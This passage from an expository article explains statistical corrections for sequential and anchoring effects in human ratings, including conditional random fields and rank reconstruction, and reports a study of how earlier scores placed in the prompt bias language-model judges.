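Compression means that people's ratings lie closer together than the true values, as with a slope below 1, and the correction spreads them out again. Removing offsets helped most, as it did in PEBS. Removing them was safe here because everyone judged the same ten distances, so nobody could have a low average just because they were given shorter ones.

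To undo sequential effects, Mozer and colleagues used a conditional random field, a statistical model that estimates a whole series of hidden values from a series of observations. Here the hidden values are the true distances and the observations are the ratings. The method has four steps:

1. Consider a possible series of true distances.
2. Give each distance in it points for how well it fits the rating at that moment, and further points for how well it fits the neighbouring distances and ratings, given how people usually err.
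3. Add up the points, and turn the totals for all possible series into probabilities.
4. Use these probabilities to estimate each distance.

The third step is

probability of a series = exp(its points) / sum of exp(points) over all possible series

During training, the researchers know the true distances and adjust the weights that determine the points to make the true series as probable as possible. They used theories of relative judgement to choose which relations the model could use. Because the points link only neighbours, a computer can work along the series step by step instead of listing every possible series. With ten possible distances, it considers only the hundred pairs of one distance and the next at each step.

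Suppose someone rates a gap 6 just after a very small gap, and only 6 and 7 are plausible. The rating itself gives 6 a point total of 1.0 and 7 a total of 0.6. But people in training tended to rate too low after small gaps, which gives 7 another 0.8 points. The totals are now 1.0 and 1.4, so the probability of 7 is

exp(1.4) / (exp(1.0) + exp(1.4)) ≈ 0.60

and the estimate is 6.6 instead of 6.

This correction assumes that new raters err in the same way as those in the training data, and that any similar dependence between neighbouring ratings is also an error. But a diner who has had a terrible meal may choose the next restaurant more carefully and rate it higher because it is better. A model trained on ratings of randomly ordered dots could wrongly lower that second rating.

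Chatbot answers have no known true values to train on. In 2011 Mozer, Link and Pashler published a version of the correction that doesn't need them. It uses only the ratings in order and a label for each item, such as a film's name. From these it estimates both people's impressions of the items and how recent judgements affect the next response. If a film scores lower after some films than after others, the method can attribute part of the difference to the order. This improves its estimates of people's impressions, which in turn improve its estimate of the effect of order. The method repeats these steps until the two sets of estimates are consistent.

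They tested the method on gaps between dots, on how much people wanted to see films after looking at advertisements for them, and on the morality of actions, and report better estimates of people's impressions. The method relies on an item making the same impression wherever it appears. If seeing one film really changes how appealing another is, the method will treat a change of opinion as a response error. It would also need items that appear more than once, but developers often collect only one rating of each chatbot answer.

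### Rebuilding the order from the scores

Wang and Pananjady's correction needs only one rating of each item and no training data. They assume that people score an item by its rank among the items so far:

score of item t = (number of items so far that are no better, including this one) / (t + 1) + noise

The first item always gets a score of about ½, since there is nothing to compare it with. Suppose five items arrive in the order worst, third, fourth, best and second-worst, where "third" and "fourth" count from the bottom. Without noise, their scores are

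1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 2/6

The last item is better than the first but scores lower, 0.33 against 0.50. Wang and Pananjady had 50 people judge circles in this order. Afterwards, 25 of them correctly remembered that the last circle was larger than the first, but 16 of those 25 had given scores that did not reflect this.

Multiplying each score by t + 1 gives the rank, counted from the bottom, at which each item entered the list: 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2. The second item goes above the first, the third and fourth each go on top, and the last goes second from the bottom. This recovers the true order. When scores are noisy, the method rounds each product to the nearest possible rank.

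The correction can reverse a correct ranking if the rater already has a stable scale. Suppose an experienced rater correctly scores three answers 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, in that order. Multiplying these scores by 2, 3 and 4 gives 1.8, 2.4 and 2.8. The nearest possible ranks are 1, 2 and 3, so the method places each new answer above the previous ones. Wang and Pananjady therefore also developed an extension for raters with prior knowledge.

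### Language models as raters

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to score answers. A model that scores each answer in a separate call isn't affected by fatigue and has no previous answer to compare with. Its response function also stays the same from month to month if developers keep the same model version and instructions. But sequential effects can return if the prompt contains earlier scores, as can happen when a program repeatedly revises an answer until the judge model accepts it.

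Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested how an earlier score in the prompt affects the scores given by eight models from 2024 and 2025. The models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In the first condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the criteria. The second condition also described the text as a revision, and the third added an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew this earlier score at random between 0 and 3.99, so it contained no information about the text. Of 192,000 attempted judgements, 185,271 produced a usable score.

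The table compares the prompts that contained an earlier score with those that contained no information about earlier attempts.

| Model | Change in average score | Change in share of passes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
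| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

For every model except Llama 3.1 8B, scores fell by more than the choice of texts could easily explain, but the fall for Llama 3.3 70B was still too small to matter.

The scores moved towards the numbers in the prompt, but the numbers may not be the only cause. Every earlier score was below the pass mark, so the prompt also implied that a previous attempt had failed. On one creative text, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 when the prompt didn't mention an earlier attempt, 4.80 when it called the text a revision, and 4.36 when it included an earlier score. An earlier score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9. On a summary, however, GPT-4.1's score rose by 0.27 points for each additional point in the earlier score, close to the pull of 0.23 that people showed in the comedy experiment.

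For the same summary, adding a warning to ignore earlier scores eliminated the pull, but including an earlier score still lowered the average score by 0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without the warning. The warning apparently stopped the model from using the earlier score's value, but not from marking down revised text in general. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the drop to 0.63 points and the pull to 0.51.

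The warning worked better when GPT-4.1 sorted advertising messages into three classes. On messages that an older program had classified correctly, a wrong earlier label in the prompt reduced GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3 to 68.5 percent. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4 percent with or without the label, so it was still highest when the prompt contained neither. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving out irrelevant earlier scores wherever possible.

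Some developers deliberately show the judge a score before it rates an answer. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes a method that gives the judge one scored example from the same category as the new question, to keep its scale consistent across questions. The judge scores the example once and is given that score when it rates each of four candidate answers. If the example's score is too high, it may shift all four ratings by a similar amount. This would hardly affect which candidate wins, but it could make the ratings harder to compare with those for other questions, which used different examples.
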